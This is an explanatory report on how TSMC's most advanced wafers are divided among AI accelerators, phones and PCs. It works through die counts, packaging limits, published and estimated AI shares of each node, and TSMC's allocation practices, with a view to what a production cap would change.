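# How AI accelerators, phones and PCs share TSMC's most advanced wafers, and what a production cap would change

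## Why phones, PCs and AI data centres need the same wafers

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, which means it makes only chips that other companies design. Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek pay it to make their most advanced chips, mostly on three generations of manufacturing process called N5, N3 and N2. The main processor in a new iPhone and the accelerators in an AI data centre are therefore made on the same machines, from the same kind of silicon disc, or wafer. TSMC reports its revenue by process and by type of product, but it doesn't publish the number of wafers it makes for each customer. The available counts are analysts' estimates or trade press reports, and they often disagree.

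### From wafer to finished chip

A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick, on which a factory (a "fab") builds many copies of a chip, called dies, at once. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it through a patterned plate called a mask, and then etches the silicon or adds material where the pattern allows. It repeats this layer by layer, building first the transistors and then the metal wiring that joins them. The finest layers at N5 and beyond need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that use it.

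The full sequence takes about 5,000 steps, according to the June 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Wafers spend much of the process waiting. They travel in batches of 25, and while a lithography machine exposes one wafer, the rest of the batch sits idle. After the last layer, the fab tests the dies and a saw cuts the wafer apart. The good dies then go into packages, which protect them and connect them to a circuit board, and the packaged chips get a final test.

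Wafers spend an average of 12 weeks in the fab, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to the trade site EMSNow. ECIA, an association of electronic component suppliers, estimates that assembly and testing add another four to eight weeks. On those figures, a wafer that enters an N3 line on 1 January yields finished chips between May and July. Accelerators seem to fit this range. The research group Epoch AI assumes that the fab makes an accelerator's main dies about 16 weeks before the product ships, although its data explorer, *AI Chip Components*, uses 12.

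A wafer start is one wafer entering this sequence, and the industry counts capacity in wafer starts per month. In August 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that N3 would reach 180,000 a month early in the fourth quarter. Utilisation is the share of capacity that a fab fills. Foundries try to keep it high because a fab costs nearly as much idle as busy, and when demand is weak, customers who want more wafers can usually get them. N3 has no spare capacity. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected effective N3 utilisation to pass 100% in the second half of 2026. Utilisation can exceed 100% because TSMC sends wafers to other fabs for some of their layers, which lets it get more output from the N3 lines. When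 N3 is this full, TSMC has to take wafers from one customer to give more to another.

### How many chips fit on a wafer

An AI accelerator takes up far more of a wafer than a phone processor does. PC Gamer's *Apple is no longer the apple of TSMC's eye* puts Apple's A19, the iPhone 17's processor, at around 100 mm². Nvidia's Rubin, a data centre GPU, contains two dies of perhaps 750 to 800 mm² each, about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

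A standard estimate of the number of whole dies on a wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. That alone gives too high a number, since dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so some of them hang over the edge. The second term subtracts an allowance for these: the circumference of the wafer divided by the diagonal of a square die. The formula ignores the narrow lanes that the saw needs between dies, and it is an approximation in other ways too. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several versions of it with exact counts, and gave coefficients that correct them for the size and shape of the die.

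With d = 300 mm the two cases come out as follows.

| | Phone SoC, 100 mm² | Accelerator die, 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer area ÷ die area | 706.9 | 88.4 |
| Allowance for the edge | 66.6 | 23.6 |
| Whole dies per wafer | about 640 | about 65 |
| Working dies, if 99.9% of square millimetres are free of defects | about 580 | about 29 |

A phone's main processor is a system on a chip (SoC), which combines the CPU, graphics and other functions on one die. The accelerator die is eight times as large, but a wafer holds only a tenth as many, because large dies waste more of the wafer's edge. Edge waste takes up about 9% of a wafer of phone chips and 27% of a wafer of accelerators.

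The last row of the table adds yield, the share of dies that work. In an example from the University of North Dakota's *Chip Manufacturing Process*, 17 good dies out of 20 make a yield of 85%, and the cost of a die is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of good dies. Yield falls as dies grow, because a larger die is more likely to contain a speck of dust or a flaw in the pattern. Teaching notes from the University of Cambridge model this by assuming that a fixed proportion of square millimetres is clean and that a die works only if all of its square millimetres are clean. TSMC does not publish its defect rates, so the 99.9% in the table is only an illustration. At that rate, about 90% of the phone dies and about 45% of the accelerator dies work. The real loss is smaller, because designers put spare circuits on large dies so that a die with some faulty circuits can be sold with those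 switched off.

A Rubin GPU uses two dies, so one wafer makes at most about 32 GPUs. The same wafer could hold 640 phone processors, so each GPU displaces roughly 20 of them, and more once yield is taken into account.

### What an accelerator needs besides the wafer

TSMC uses a fairly simple package for advanced phone processors, called InFO-PoP, which joins the SoC to ordinary memory chips in one thin unit. An accelerator has to read data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

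TSMC connects the stacks to the processor with a packaging method called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Workers in a separate plant mount the accelerator dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring, then fix the assembly to a base that connects it to the circuit board. Interposers are made on their own wafers, so the industry also measures CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. This is separate from the count of wafers that carry N5, N3 or N2 dies, though the two are easy to confuse.

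CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) matter to phone buyers because they have sometimes been scarcer than the dies. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge dies. It infers that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year. If so, those limits also protected phones to some extent, because Nvidia had little use for more N3 or N5 wafers than it could package. TSMC has since removed much of that protection by expanding CoWoS capacity, which rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to the estimates Epoch AI uses. By September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) was reporting simultaneous shortages of N3, N2 and CoWoS.

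### N5, N3 and N2

A node is a generation of manufacturing process. Node names used to track a measurement on the transistor, but "3 nm" no longer gives the size of any particular part of the chip. A new node fits more transistors into each square millimetre and uses less electricity for each calculation. N5 entered volume production in 2020, and TSMC's "4 nm" processes are refinements of it. N3 followed at the end of 2022, and N2 in the last quarter of 2025, according to Jacobs in *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*. N2 should run 10–15% faster than N3E, an improved N3, at the same power, or use 25–30% less power at the same speed.

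Designers of chips for phones and data centres both pay for the power efficiency of advanced nodes. A phone has a small battery and no fan. A data centre has a large electricity bill and a limit on how much power it can draw, so more efficient chips let it do more computing within that limit. TSMC therefore develops each node for both markets. Its website describes N5 as "optimized for both smartphones and HPC". HPC, or high-performance computing, is TSMC's category for data-centre and PC chips, including accelerators. Its 2024 annual report lists AI accelerators, PC processors, consumer graphics chips and server processors together as products of its advanced nodes. Some variants, such as N4X and N3X, serve only one of these markets and accept more current leakage in exchange for speed, but they are adjustments within a node family rather than a separate process for AI.

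For a few years, the newest phones and AI accelerators used different nodes. Apple had already moved its phones to N3, while Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's sixth-generation TPU and Amazon's Trainium2 use N5-family processes. That separation ended in 2026, when accelerators also moved to N3. The Decoder reports that Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3, AMD's MI350 series and Google's newer TPUs all use N3, the same node as Apple's A19 phone chip.

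A company that cannot get enough N3 wafers cannot simply run its design on N5, because a chip design is made for one process. Engineers draw the layout with a design kit that TSMC supplies for that process. The kit contains models of how the transistors behave and design rules, which set how narrow each line may be and how close it may sit to its neighbour. Engineers also fill much of the die with ready-made blocks, such as memory arrays and connections to other chips, which suppliers have verified on that process. N3 places transistor gates 6 nm closer together than N5 does, according to James in *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*, so an N5 layout does not fit N3. N2 also uses a different type of transistor. N5 and N3 use FinFETs, in which current flows through upright fins with the gate on three sides, while N2 uses nanosheets, which are thin horizontal layers surrounded by the gate. To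 move a design to another node, a company must redo the layout, check its speed and power consumption again, pay for a new set of masks and test the first samples.

Moving a chip design between processes in the same family is easier, with exceptions. Designs that follow N5's rules can be made on N4, and N2P, the improved N2, keeps N2's rules unchanged. But moving from the original N3 to N3E was not smooth, as SemiWiki noted, because TSMC had changed the rules significantly to improve yield.

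Manufacturing tools are easier to move between nodes than chip designs are. N3 reuses 85–90% of the tools that N5 needs, Tom's Hardware reports, so TSMC can convert N5 lines to N3 over time. Within a single node, a line that makes phone processors can also make accelerators once the accelerator's designer has finished the design and supplied the masks. TSMC routinely makes many products side by side, and in 2025 it made 12,682 different ones for 534 customers. An N3 wafer start can therefore go to either Apple or Nvidia, and the company that doesn't get it has to wait for the next one.

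### Why so much of it comes from TSMC

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's chip fabrication on processes from 5 nm to 3 nm. It puts world output on these processes at 3.2–3.5 million wafers in the year to August 2025, or about 280,000 a month.

This lead comes partly from TSMC's spending of nearly $240 billion on capacity in ten years, which few firms could match, but more from its experience. A fab raises its yield by finding and removing the causes of defects, and it learns faster the more wafers it runs. Designers prefer the foundry with the better yield, their orders pay for the next node, and more ready-made design blocks become available for the processes that most of them use. A head start has not been enough to overcome these advantages. Samsung shipped 3 nm chips in mid-2022, about half a year before TSMC announced volume production of N3, but TSMC still won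 most of the market.

Samsung and Intel remain the two alternatives to TSMC. Samsung planned to reach about 21,000 wafers a month at 2 nm by the end of 2026, according to *TSMC osiągnie miesięcznie 140 000 wafli w litografii 2 nm*, an article on the Polish hardware site PurePC. The article's forecast of 140,000 for TSMC now looks high, as later reports put N2, TSMC's 2 nm process, nearer 90,000 or 100,000. Even on those numbers, Samsung would have less than a quarter of TSMC's capacity. Intel's newest large fab, which runs its 18A process, should reach about 40,000 wafer starts a month when complete, but Intel uses its fabs chiefly for its own processors. Of the $17.8 billion that its foundry division earned in 2025, Tom's Hardware attributes $307 million to outside customers, mostly for packaging. A company that lost its place at TSMC would find some capacity elsewhere, but it would first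 have to redesign its chip for a different firm's process. Switching packaging suppliers would be no easier, because a single firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI accelerators use, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*.

Some proposals for international agreements on AI would limit chip production, partly because advanced AI needs chips that only a few fabs make, so there are few sites to monitor. Those fabs also make the processors in most new high-end phones and many PCs. Before yield losses, a thousand wafers is enough for about 640,000 phone processors or the dies for about 32,000 Rubin GPUs. How a limit would affect the price and supply of ordinary devices depends on whether it counts wafers or only accelerators, and on which customers TSMC serves first with the remaining wafers.

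## How much of each node goes to AI

AI's share of TSMC's most advanced wafers depends on the node and the year, and it rose quickly between 2025 and 2026. In the *Methodology* of its chip dataset, Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about a tenth of the world's N5 and N3 wafers in 2025. For N3 alone, Chiam, Xie and Wang of SemiAnalysis put AI's share at nearly 60% in 2026 and expected 86% in 2027 (*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, 2026). Neither estimate comes from TSMC, which doesn't break down a node's revenue by product type.

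### What TSMC reports

TSMC reports revenue by node and by product category, which it calls a platform, on its quarterly earnings calls. The node figures are percentages of wafer revenue, which excludes income from packaging, testing and making masks. The platform figures are percentages of total revenue. The 2025 column below comes from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and the figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from the Chinese transcript of the October call in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*.

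| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $122bn | $35.9bn | $40.2bn | $46.7bn |
| N2, share of wafer revenue | – | – | 3% | 8% |
| N3 | 24% | 25% | 30% | 33% |
| N5 | 36% | 36% | 33% | 28% |
| N7 | 14% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| HPC, share of total revenue | 58% | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Smartphone | 29% | 26% | 22% | 21% |

N3 has overtaken N5 as TSMC's highest-earning node. N5, N3 and N2 together brought in 69% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 60% for N5 and N3 in 2025.

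The smartphone row shows a falling share of a growing total, so phone revenue has not necessarily fallen. Smartphones' 21% of $46.7 billion is $9.8 billion, more than the 2025 average of about $8.8 billion a quarter. Phone chip sales are seasonal, though, and were about $10.8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. HPC revenue rose from an average of $17.7 billion a quarter in 2025 to nearly $32 billion. So far, TSMC has added HPC revenue without replacing its phone business.

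HPC also covers many chips unrelated to AI, such as those in game consoles, as Tom's Hardware noted in *TSMC posts record quarter results*. The 68% includes processors for cheap laptops as well as Rubin GPUs.

TSMC gives one figure for accelerators alone. On the January 2026 call, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said they brought in a "high-teens percent" of total revenue in 2025. If that means 17–19%, accelerators earned $21–23 billion of TSMC's $122 billion. HPC as a whole earned about $71 billion, so accelerators made up less than a third of it, and other kinds of chip brought in the remaining $48–50 billion.

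Some of that remainder also ends up in AI data centres. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, were giving CPUs a larger role there again and adding to demand for accelerators. Any figure for "AI wafers" therefore depends on whether it includes the CPUs that run alongside the accelerators and the switches that connect them.

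TSMC's accelerator forecast is a weak guide to accelerators' share of revenue in 2026. In January the company expected accelerator revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. It now expects total revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). At those rates, accelerators would make up about a fifth of revenue in 2026, hardly more than the year before. Yet HPC's share has risen ten percentage points. Either accelerators have outgrown the forecast, or CPUs and networking chips have grown very fast too. Wei said in October that the forecast might be conservative, as EconoTimes reported in *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026).

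### How Epoch AI counts the wafers

Epoch AI estimates how many wafers the world's fabs produced and how many went into accelerators, then divides the second number by the first. It publishes the prices, yields and time lags it assumes, so others can repeat the calculation.

To estimate supply, it divides each node's revenue by an assumed price per wafer: $20,000 for N3, $17,500 for N5 and $18,500 for the 4 nm variants of N5. For example, N3 earned $8.01 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Dividing by TSMC's 90% share of world capacity gives a world total of 445,000. The worldwide total for 2025 is 1.42 million N3 wafers and 2.41 million N5 wafers, or 3.83 million together.

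Prices are the weak point in this half of the calculation. TSMC doesn't publish them, and customers may pay different amounts depending on order size and node variant. Epoch AI allows for a range of $17,000 to $22,000 per N3 wafer. It also found that its N3 wafer counts for every quarter of 2025 were 4–13% higher than those from SemiAnalysis's separate model. The two would agree if the average N3 wafer had cost about $21,600 instead of $20,000.

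To find out how many wafers went into accelerators, Epoch AI begins with the number of chips sold. Chip companies report revenue rather than units, so it divides their accelerator revenue by estimated selling prices. It then converts chips into wafers:

wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Epoch AI estimates die yields of 50–85% on advanced nodes. It also counts packaging yield, because the dies in a failed CoWoS package are usually lost. For example, a wafer holds enough dies for about 32 Rubin GPUs. If 70% of the dies and 97% of the packages work, a wafer yields about 22 finished GPUs, and making a million GPUs takes about 46,000 wafers.

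Epoch AI then adjusts for time, because accelerators sold in one quarter often contain dies made in the previous quarter. It assumes that the fab finishes each wafer ten weeks before the sale. Ten weeks is 77% of a 13-week quarter, so it assigns 77% of the wafers to the previous quarter and 23% to the quarter of the sale.

An estimate of AI's share also has to count chips that companies have made but not yet sold, because those chips have already used wafers. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, of which $8.8 billion was finished goods and another $8.8 billion was still in production. Epoch AI estimates the number of GPUs in stock by attributing 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and dividing that amount by the cost of making one, since company accounts record stock at cost. Two groups of older chips need separate treatment. US export restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000–700,000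 H20 GPUs that it could not sell, and Reuters reported that it had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025.

The same approach doesn't work for Google and Amazon. Their suppliers hold the unfinished chips, so the chips don't appear in the two companies' accounts. Epoch AI instead extrapolates from their 2025 output, and says the result is probably an undercount.

With these adjustments, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 10% of the world's N5 and N3 wafers in 2025, up from 7.1% in 2024. Nvidia alone used 7.4%. The four companies also used roughly 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM. The wafers cost them $7.0 billion of the $52.1 billion they spent on accelerator components, and HBM accounted for most of the rest. So AI chip designers could pay a good deal more per wafer without adding much to the cost of the finished product.

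The 10% is lower than the 12% mentioned earlier, which Epoch AI gives in a separate data insight, mainly because Epoch AI divides by a different total in each. The number of accelerator wafers is nearly the same. 10% of 3.83 million is about 380,000, and 12% of 3.4 million is about 410,000. In the data insight, Epoch AI used a lag of 16 weeks instead of ten, so it compared the accelerators of 2025 with wafers made between September 2024 and August 2025. Output was growing, so that earlier period had fewer wafers.

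AI accelerators used about 12% to 16% of N5 wafers in 2025 and at most about 7% of N3 wafers. These limits come from Epoch AI's totals, since Epoch doesn't publish separate percentages for the two nodes. Nvidia's 7.4% comes to about 280,000 wafers, all on the N5 family, which is about 12% of N5. The other three designers used about 100,000 wafers across the two nodes. If all of those were N5 wafers, AI's share of N5 would be about 16%, and if they were all N3 wafers, its share of N3 would be about 7%.

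The other 90% of the wafers include more than phone and PC chips. Epoch AI groups everything outside its four designers under "Other", which includes Apple's and Qualcomm's chips, server CPUs, networking chips, accelerators from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, any idle capacity, and any error in the estimate.

TSMC's own accelerator figure suggests that the real share was higher than 10%. The four designers Epoch AI covers spent $15.3 billion, with $7.0 billion going to wafers and $8.3 billion to CoWoS. Wei's "high-teens percent" comes to $21–23 billion. Companies outside the four account for part of the $5–8 billion difference, and some of it may be testing or chips on older nodes. But if all of it were N5 and N3 wafers, AI would have brought in 20–23% of TSMC's revenue from those nodes, so 10% looks closer to a minimum than to a midpoint.

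### Why the same method gives too many N3 wafers in 2026

Epoch AI's series ends with the last quarter of 2025. TSMC has since published three more quarters of revenue, so Epoch AI's method for estimating supply is easy to extend to those quarters.

The calculation needs wafer revenue, and TSMC publishes the node shares but not the amount that they are shares of. The third quarter of 2025 supplies a ratio. N3 made up 23% of wafer revenue, according to TSMC (2025), and Epoch AI puts N3's revenue at $6.64 billion. Wafer revenue was therefore about $28.9 billion, or 87% of the total of $33.1 billion. Packaging explains much of the remainder: Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* has TSMC confirming that advanced packaging was approaching 10% of revenue. Applying 87% to the third quarter of 2026 gives:

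$46.7 billion × 0.87 × 0.33 ≈ $13.4 billion of N3 revenue

$13.4 billion ÷ $20,000 ≈ 670,000 wafers, or about 223,000 a month

That is more than TSMC seems able to make. Trade press reports put N3 at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the third quarter, and according to the report that TrendForce relayed in August, it would reach 180,000 only in the fourth. At 160,000 to 175,000 a month, TSMC would have made 480,000 to 525,000 wafers in the third quarter. To earn $13.4 billion from them, it would have had to charge an average of $25,500 to $28,000 each.

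A large price rise is one possible explanation. N3 used to be less profitable than the rest of TSMC's business, but in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) the finance chief, Wendell Huang, expected its gross margin to pass the company average in the second half of the year. That average rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Higher prices would help N3 pass it, but TSMC credits the improvement in margins mainly to lower costs and fuller fabs, and Huang has described its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". The average price of an N3 wafer could also rise without any change to the price list, if more customers bought the more expensive variants.

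Higher output could also explain part of the gap. TSMC says that it is converting N5 tools to N3 and sharing capacity among N7, N5 and N3, which lets it finish more N3 wafers than the N3 lines could handle alone. It also sold some wafers from stock. Its inventory fell from 87 days to 82 in the third quarter, which it attributed mainly to higher wafer shipments, but five days is only about a twentieth of a quarter. The gap is harder to explain because most of the wafers that TSMC shipped between July and September had started production in the spring, when N3 had less capacity.

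Higher prices or a richer mix therefore seem likely to explain most of the difference, with extra output explaining some of it. If AI chips used 300,000 N3 wafers in the quarter, for example, they would account for 45% of 670,000 wafers but 57–63% of the 480,000 to 525,000 that the capacity reports imply. Extending Epoch AI's method into 2026 with its 2025 prices will therefore understate AI's share of N3.

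### How AI came to use most of N3

Chiam and colleagues model what each customer orders and what TSMC can make. They estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and that phones and CPUs take most of the rest. They expect AI demand to equal 86% of N3 output in 2027. SemiAnalysis sells the models behind these numbers, so outsiders can't check the inputs as they can with Epoch AI's.

Their 60% and Epoch AI's 10% describe different years, and the mix of N3 customers changed a great deal in between. Until 2025 the main ones were Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel, which used the node for phone and PC chips, including Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake processors. Google's TPU v7 and AMD's MI350 were the only large accelerators on N3. Rubin and Trainium3 joined them in 2026, and Google increased its TPU orders sharply, partly to supply Anthropic.

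The figures also cover different nodes. Epoch AI's percentage is for N5 and N3 together, and TSMC makes more N5 wafers than N3 wafers. If AI took 60% of N3 and 15% of N5, and TSMC shipped 1.8 million N3 wafers and 2.6 million N5 wafers in the year, AI's combined share would be about 33%.

The two estimates differ in scope too. Epoch AI counts only the dies inside accelerators from the four designers it covers. Chiam and colleagues add the host CPUs, which manage the accelerators and feed them data, and the networking chips that link them. Nvidia uses N3 for the Vera CPU in its Rubin systems and for the NVLink 6 switches that connect the GPUs. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 network switch and the signal processors in some optical links also use N3. TSMC includes HBM base dies, which sit at the bottom of a memory stack and control the memory dies above, among its N3 products for HPC and AI. A rule that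 limited only accelerators would not cover any of these chips.

Even with these differences, the two estimates don't fully agree. At an average of 150,000 wafers a month, N3 would produce 1.8 million wafers in 2026, and AI's share would be about a million. Epoch AI counted about 380,000 for 2025, on both nodes. Packaging limits how much accelerator production could have grown since then. On the year-end estimates that Epoch AI uses, average CoWoS capacity rises by nearly 60% between 2025 and 2026. If accelerators kept the same ratio of dies to packaging, they would need about 600,000 wafers, some of them on N5. Host CPUs and networking chips would have to account for the other 400,000 or more N3 wafers, which seems like a lot. SemiAnalysis may have overestimated AI's use of N3, or Epoch AI may have undercounted accelerators in 2025. Wei's revenue figure gives some reason to think that Epoch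 AI's count was too low.

TSMC's published revenue can be used to roughly check the 60% without relying on either model. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, N3 revenue rose from about $8.0 billion to about $13.4 billion, while smartphone revenue across all nodes fell from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion. The extra $5.4 billion is 40% of N3's revenue in the later quarter, and nearly all of it came from other customers unless phone makers moved a large amount of work from N5 to N3. Including the HPC chips that were already on N3 in 2025 would raise that share. Cars and connected devices also use some N3, but together they bring in only 8% of TSMC's revenue. This estimate measures revenue and covers all HPC, so it can't confirm 60% for AI, but it is consistent with a share of that size. When asked in April which applications were behind the demand that led TSMC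 to expand N3, Wei said it was "still the HPC AI applications".

The 86% for 2027 is less certain because Chiam and colleagues published it in March 2026, before TSMC had announced all of its new N3 capacity. One new fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should begin volume production in the first half of 2027, and the second Arizona fab should follow in the third quarter, slightly earlier than TSMC had planned. Another Tainan fab, which TSMC announced in October, will not contribute until 2028. More N3 wafers would leave more for other customers, unless AI companies buy those too. Phone makers are also moving their newest chips to N2, as planned, so a lower share of N3 for phones in 2027 will not necessarily mean fewer phones. Chiam and colleagues think the shortage has sped up the move, and they expect products that stay on N3 to get fewer wafers than their makers want.

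### N5, N2 and the three nodes together

AI's share of N5 has probably grown since 2025, though no estimate has been published for 2026. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin GPUs in 2026, and Blackwell uses the N5 family. TSMC has also been converting N5 tools to N3. N5 revenue was about $11.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, only slightly above the $10.8 billion of a year earlier. Accelerator production on N5 probably grew faster than that, in which case AI now uses more than the 12–16% of N5 implied by Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

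N2 is harder to judge because it is so new. Market Business News, in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reported that N2 made up 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.2 billion, up from 3% in the second. TSMC describes strong demand for N2 from both smartphone and HPC or AI customers but doesn't give the split. Among the main accelerator families for 2026, Chiam and colleagues place only AMD's MI400 on N2, and only its compute dies; its other logic dies are on N3. AI is therefore probably a minority user of N2 for now. TSMC expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027, and AI's share could change quickly if later accelerators move there.

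| Node | Best estimate of AI's share | Period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 12–16% of wafers, accelerators only | 2025 | Derived from Epoch AI's totals. It leaves out smaller designers, and TSMC's accelerator revenue suggests that the true share could be up to twice as high. Probably higher in 2026. |
| N3 | 7% of wafers or less, accelerators only | 2025 | Same source and same gaps. |
| N3 | Just under 60% of output, with host CPUs and networking | 2026 | SemiAnalysis's private model. TSMC's revenue is consistent with it, but CoWoS capacity suggests that it could be too high. |
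| N3 | 86% of output, on the same count | 2027 | A forecast from March 2026, before TSMC announced some of its new capacity. |
| N2 | Probably a minority | 2026 | No published estimate. The judgement rests on which accelerators use the node. |

In the third quarter of 2026, N3 brought in 48% of leading-edge wafer revenue, N5 41% and N2 12%. If AI accounts for 58% of N3, 14% of N5 and none of N2, its share of the total would be roughly a third. If its N5 share is twice as high and it also accounts for a quarter of N2, the total rises to about 42%. AI's share of wafers would be a few points lower than its share of revenue, because N3 wafers cost more than N5 wafers. By either measure, phones, PCs, ordinary servers and other products still used more than half of TSMC's leading-edge output in 2026.

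## How TSMC divides wafers among its customers

TSMC allocates much of its leading-edge wafer capacity years before production, when customers choose a node and forecast how many chips they will need. If they request more than it can make, it gives them fewer wafers than they asked for instead of raising prices until some drop out. Much of the evidence for how it does this comes from its executives' remarks on earnings calls and from trade press reports that rely on unnamed people in the supply chain.

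### How TSMC plans its capacity

TSMC (2026) told investors in January that chip companies now start working with it at least two to three years before they need wafers. Since a chip design fits only one process, TSMC learns early which one a product will use. It also talks to the companies that buy its customers' chips, which in AI are mainly cloud providers that run data centres and rent out computing power. C.C. Wei said these providers were also asking TSMC directly for capacity.

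TSMC then compares two estimates of demand. The bottom-up estimate adds up what customers expect to order, and the top-down estimate starts from the likely size of the whole market. The bottom-up total tends to be too high. On TSMC's July call, Wei said he believed every customer told him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He attributed this to the optimism of chief executives, whose job is to be aggressive. Double counting probably inflates the total further. If Nvidia and AMD both expect to supply the same data centre, both include it in their forecasts, though only one will get the order.

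A shortage makes forecasts even less reliable. An analyst on the July call suggested that demand for N3 and newer processes was 30–50% higher than TSMC's supply. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap very big. If the analyst is right, customers receive on average 67–77% of the wafers they want. A company that expects a cut of that size has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

Wei therefore tries to find out whether buyers can use the chips. In January he said he had spent much of the previous three or four months talking to cloud providers, who showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses. He also checked their finances and found them "very rich". TSMC looked at the supply of electricity, turbines, cooling systems and server racks, and by July it was following the construction of AI data centres so that its chips wouldn't end up in storage. The cloud providers told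 Wei that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck and that he needn't worry about anything else. They had an interest in saying so, because they wanted more chips.

A wrong demand forecast would cost TSMC more than most of its customers. A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, and TSMC has to pay for the equipment whether or not the orders arrive. According to Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage*, a newsletter article from January 2026, depreciation made up 45% of TSMC's cost of revenue in 2024, compared with 5.7% for Nvidia, which owns no fabs.

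The analyst Benedict Evans has criticised TSMC for expanding too slowly to meet Nvidia's orders. Chiam and colleagues write that AI demand caught TSMC unprepared, because the AI build-out began in late 2022 but the company's capital spending didn't exceed its earlier peak until 2025. Culpium thinks the criticism is unfair, since TSMC would be left with the equipment if demand fell. In any case, TSMC can't fix the shortage quickly. Wei said its 2026 investment would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027.

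TSMC's N3 capacity also reflects who the node's customers used to be. TSMC (2026) explained in April that it normally stops adding capacity to a node after reaching a target, and it presumably set the N3 target when phone and PC companies were the main buyers. It is now making an exception and building more N3 fabs, mainly to meet demand from AI.

Customers can back up their forecasts by promising to buy a certain volume or by prepaying part of the price. TSMC doesn't publish the terms, and the best figures available are for Apple. *Apple-TSMC*, a SemiAnalysis history of the partnership by Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026), reports that Apple's purchase obligations to its manufacturers rose from $8.7 billion in 2010 to $71 billion in 2022, and were $56.2 billion in 2025. Most of the 2025 total is for other suppliers, as Apple paid TSMC about $24 billion that year. In their view, Apple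 was the only company rich enough to fund new leading-edge capacity in advance for a decade, and Nvidia has now become the second.

The large AI labs have signed multi-year commitments for computing power, and Chiam and colleagues think these commitments make accelerator demand easier for TSMC to predict. TSMC doesn't invest in its customers or their customers, although some chip companies now invest in the AI firms that buy their products.

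### Why price alone doesn't decide

When an analyst asked in July whether TSMC could charge more, Wei said he wouldn't suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold because his customers could not survive it. He admitted envying a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 67.7%.

Such an increase would hurt phone makers much more than AI companies. Suppose an N3 wafer costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. With the yields used earlier, it provides about 22 finished Rubin GPUs or about 580 phone processors, so the wafer cost is about $910 per GPU and $34 per phone processor. At five times the wafer price, those costs would be about $4,550 and $172. Nvidia sells its data-centre GPUs for tens of thousands of dollars each, at a gross margin of more than 70%, and could absorb the extra $3,600. A phone maker would struggle to absorb an extra $138 on a single part. If TSMC auctioned its N3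 wafers, AI companies would probably outbid phone makers for as many as they could package and fit with memory.

TSMC does raise prices, but by much less than that. Culpium's unnamed sources say Wei visited Apple in August 2025 to tell it to expect the largest increase in years. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (June 2026) reported that N3 prices were expected to rise 15% in the second half of the year. Starting from $20,000 a wafer, that would add about $136 to the wafer cost of a Rubin GPU and $5 to that of a phone processor, which is too little to make either buyer give up its wafers. Wendell Huang, TSMC's finance chief, said in January that price rises over the previous few years had only covered the rising cost of tools, materials and labour.

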